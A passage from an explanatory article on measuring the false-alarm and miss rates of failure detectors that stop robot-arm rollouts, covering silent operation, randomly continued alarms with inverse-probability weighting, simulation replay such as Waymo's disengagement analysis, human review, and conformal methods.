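The formula assumes that the policy and its working conditions don't change, that no two scores are equal, and that the engineers use only new, completed successes each time. At 1,200 rollouts a week, 99 successes take less than a day to collect. A program that recalibrated every working day would reach a 40% false-alarm rate in two weeks. Mixing in older successes would slow that increase.

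The drift can look like an improvement. If the highest scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector that catches 80% of failures at the first threshold catches about 99% at the tenth. Observed failures then fall from 4 per 1,000 rollouts to about 0.25 per 1,000. Someone who tracked only completed rollouts would conclude that the policy almost never fails, even though the detector now stops the arm in two of every five attempts that would have succeeded.

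If the policy hasn't changed, the engineers can keep the original threshold, which they set before alarms could stop the robot. If they have to recalibrate, they can keep the stopped rollouts in the ranking and treat them all as successes that scored higher than every completed rollout. This can only make the threshold higher than it needs to be, so the false-alarm limit still holds.

With 931 completed successes and 65 stops, the ranking has 996 places. For a 10% limit, the threshold is the 898th smallest score, which belongs to a completed success. For a 5% limit, it is the 948th smallest, which belongs to a stopped rollout. The engineers can't calculate this threshold because they don't know how high that rollout's score would have gone. Completed rollouts can therefore justify lowering a threshold, but they don't show how far to raise one.

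### Silent operation

The most complete remedy is to run the detector silently, so that it records when it would have raised an alarm but doesn't stop the robot. Every rollout then has an outcome, and the engineers can count both false alarms and missed failures. Xu et al. and Park et al., among others, test detectors in much the same way, on rollouts whose outcomes are all known.

Silent operation lets failures happen that the detector could have stopped. If the detector misses 20% of failures, the engineers would have to allow about 47 failures it would have caught in order to observe 59. That may be fine for an arm that sorts cubes, but if failures could hurt someone, the engineers need a separate safeguard, such as a screen. They could also replace dangerous objects with harmless ones, but a detector might score a foam cup differently from a glass one.

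Running a new detector silently while an old one can still stop the arm doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the old detector stops 16 of 20 failures, and the new one flags 3 of the 4 that remain. The new detector might flag any number of the other 16, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The four failures the old detector missed are also a poor sample, since they may be unusually hard to detect.

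### Letting a random share of alarmed rollouts continue

Engineers can keep most of the protection by letting a random share of alarmed rollouts continue. Suppose a computer randomly picks one alarm in five, so that 13 of the 65 alarmed rollouts run to the end, and 3 of them fail. Each of the 13 represents five alarmed rollouts, so the engineers estimate that 15 of the 65 would have failed if all had continued. With the 4 failures that raised no alarm, the estimated miss rate is 4 / (4 + 15), or 21%.

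Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because it weights each observed outcome by one divided by its chance of being observed. The Begg–Greenes correction gives the same answer here by applying the failure share among the verified alarms, 3 in 13, to all 65.

The miss-rate estimate is very uncertain. With 3 failures in 13 continued rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alarms that are real runs from 5% to 54%. That puts the miss rate between about 10% and 55%, even before allowing for chance variation in the four misses. One failure more or fewer among the 13 would change the estimate to 17% or 29%. Medical researchers have the same problem, and the prostate-test study concludes that corrections are inadequate when the data contain few false negatives. After 10,000 rollouts, or about eight weeks, the engineers might have 32 failures in 130 continued rollouts,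 which would narrow the range for the miss rate to roughly 16% to 26%.

The ten continued rollouts that succeed also help correct the drift. The engineers know their full scores, and each counts as five successes above the old threshold. Together they represent 50 of an estimated 981 successes, or about 5%, so a weighted recalibration would leave the threshold roughly where it was.

The choice of which rollouts continue has to be random. If an operator instead picked the 13 that looked least worrying and only one failed, counting that failure five times would give a miss rate of 44%, about twice the true one. The probability of continuing may differ between alarms if the engineers record it. They could let rollouts continue after half of the mild alarms and a twentieth of the severe ones, then count each observed outcome 2 or 20 times, respectively. But the robot must always stop after an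 alarm that could signal an injury, so what would have happened next is never observed, and weighting can't make up for that.

### Replaying stopped rollouts in simulation

Simulation can finish a rollout without risking the real robot. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for its self-driving cars. During 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, trained operators sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time. For each takeover (a disengagement), Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise.

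1. The simulation starts from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration, and runs the software version that was driving at the time.
2. It compares the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If the paths overlap, a model of human reactions predicts how the other person would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touch, the event counts as a simulated contact.

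The reaction model matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and maintained its speed. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so replaying that driver's recorded path in a simulation where the car slows would produce a collision that probably wouldn't have happened.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, compared with 18 real ones, including one in a car with nobody behind the wheel. Leaving out the disengagements would have hidden more than half of the contacts. It would also have hidden five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag did or probably would have deployed. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*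 (2020), Waymo also uses test tracks to check assumptions such as how hard the car brakes, and doesn't consider simulation alone enough to decide that a car is ready.

Replaying a robot arm is harder in some respects. Waymo had to simulate only a few seconds after each disengagement, and a car normally touches nothing but the road. An arm might need another minute to finish its task, and the result may depend on how a cup slides between two fingers, which simulators often get wrong.

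The closest robot work is probably *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), which ran two VLAs for 1,562 rollouts, entirely in simulation, and saved the full state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps. All the rollouts ran to their end, and 262 failed. The study then returned to the saved states and tried either continuing or a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases any object it holds and backs away. This gave 128,340 alternative endings.

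They first checked that the replays were faithful. In 3,000 tests, the restored robot repeated its recorded movements exactly. But a separate test found an error in how they had restored noisy camera images, so they reran the affected rollouts. Engineers replaying a real arm's rollouts would need a similar test, perhaps one that replays completed rollouts from the middle and compares the simulated outcomes with the real ones.

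RESCUE also shows that a stopped rollout may have no single hidden outcome, because the same state can lead to success in one replay and failure in the next. Engineers can replay each stopped rollout many times, use the fraction of replays that fail as its failure probability, and add up these probabilities. If 10 of the 65 rollouts fail in 90% of replays, 20 in 30% and 35 in 3%, the expected number of failures is about 16. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues deliberately use a more cautious estimate, in which two successes in four replays count as a 35% chance of success. That suits their question of whether a rollout can still be saved, but adding up such estimates would overstate the number of failures.

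Their results suggest that drift in the false-alarm rate could make a detector not worth using. On one set of 481 simulated tasks, they used a detector that checks whether the arm has stopped moving. They tuned it to a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new rollouts was 7.25%. It caught 88% of failures, but at step 133 of 220 on average, so stopping saved little time, while each false alarm meant a reset and a new attempt. They calculated that the detector was worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 1%. A version of SAFE tuned to the same 5% target had an average false-alarm rate of 26.5%.

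Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues say that engineers can compute this break-even rate from ordinary execution logs. But the calculation needs the failure rate, the share of failures caught and the time that falsely stopped rollouts would have taken to finish. Logs contain these figures only if alarms didn't stop the robot. All 262 failures were timeouts, and the costs were assumed, so the 1% figure wouldn't apply to an arm that drops cups.

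### Asking people what would have happened

A person can watch the recording of a stopped rollout and judge how it would have ended. This is safe and takes little effort. It works well when the failure is already visible, such as a part on the floor, but it is harder when the arm has only hesitated. In a reel-packing test on a real robot, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failure events, and 13 of the 15 recoveries that followed succeeded. The successful recoveries alone wouldn't show that those alarms were right, because a rollout that was going well might also succeed after an unnecessary recovery, so someone has to judge the event itself.

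Reviewers don't have to decide every case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently agree, if there is reason to think the agreement reflects expertise. Suppose reviewers agree that 12 of the 65 stopped rollouts would have failed and 40 would have succeeded, but disagree about the other 13. If the agreed judgements are correct, between 12 and 25 would have failed, and the miss rate is between 14% and 25%.

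The engineers can test the reviewers on completed rollouts by cutting each recording at the moment its score peaked and asking the reviewers how the rollout ended. They should mix these clips with the ones from stopped rollouts. But completed rollouts never scored above the threshold, so reviewers who judge them well might still misjudge the stopped ones.

Human interventions raise the same question. In interactive imitation learning, a person corrects the robot while it works, and the policy learns from the corrections. A takeover shows only that somebody expected trouble or wanted to help, so labeling every takeover a failure can be wrong. The drone study by Feldman and colleagues uses human stops much like failure labels. At Waymo, treating every disengagement as a prevented collision would have been wrong more than 99.9% of the time, partly because most disengagements had nothing to do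 with safety. Some failures may also go unlabeled because the person doesn't notice them in time to step in.

### Conformal methods for occasional feedback

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) develops a conformal method for feedback that arrives only some of the time. Its system, ConformalDAgger, draws an interval around the robot's planned action. The interval grows when an expert's action falls outside it and shrinks slightly when the action falls inside. When the interval gets too wide, the robot asks for help.

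Let q be the width, α the share of expert actions allowed outside the interval, γ the step size and p the probability of getting feedback. Each time feedback arrives, the update is

new q = q + (γ / p) × (error − α),

where the error is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Without feedback, q stays the same. Dividing by p is inverse-probability weighting again. If feedback arrives a fifth of the time, each observation moves the interval five times as far.

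When the expert in a simulated task suddenly changed where a cup should go, ConformalDAgger requested more help, and the share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to 60%. With a method based on disagreement between several policies, that share stayed near 30%. On a real arm wiping a whiteboard, ConformalDAgger also requested more help when the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. The interface there requested feedback at random 20% of the time, so the researchers knew p. If a person stepped in only when something looked wrong, p would be much harder to know.

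The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues guarantees that the share of expert actions outside the interval approaches α in the long run, even if conditions change. This guarantee should be read as an average over when feedback happens to arrive, because a long stretch without feedback would leave a bad interval unchanged. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robot deployments are finite, and their algorithm also resets the interval at the start of each deployment episode.

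The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A robot can copy the expert's movement closely and still drop a slippery cup, or succeed by a route the expert wouldn't have chosen.

A similar update could in principle track a miss rate. For a 10% target, engineers would lower the threshold by 0.9 of a step after each missed failure and raise it by 0.1 of a step after each caught one. These changes cancel out when the detector catches nine failures for every miss. If only a fifth of rollouts continue after an alarm, each caught failure the engineers observe has to raise the threshold by 0.5 of a step. If every alarm stops the robot, they never observe a caught failure, so the threshold can only fall until alarms stop almost every rollout.

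### Reporting and narrowing the bounds

When none of these remedies is available, the engineers can report the whole range, 5.8% to 100%. They can sometimes narrow it using a failure rate measured before alarms could stop the arm. If 20 of 1,000 earlier rollouts failed and now 4 of 1,000 fail without an alarm, the estimated miss rate is 4/20, or 20%. This estimate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points because both counts are small.

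This works only while the policy and its tasks stay the same. Suppose retraining cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but 4 rollouts in 1,000 still fail without an alarm. The miss rate is now 40%, but a calculation using the old failure rate would give 20%.

Engineers can also use different methods for tasks of different danger. Suppose an arm with the same totals handles both plastic parts and hot liquids. Of its 65 alarms, 40 involve plastic parts, and the engineers let the arm continue after a random 8 of those. If 2 of the 8 runs fail, that suggests about 10 of the 40 would have failed. The engineers always stop the arm after the 25 alarms involving hot liquids, so between 0 and 25 of those runs might have failed. The overall miss rate is then between 10% and 29%, before allowing for sampling error. If one of the four silent failures involved hot liquid, the miss rate for hot liquids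 alone could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.
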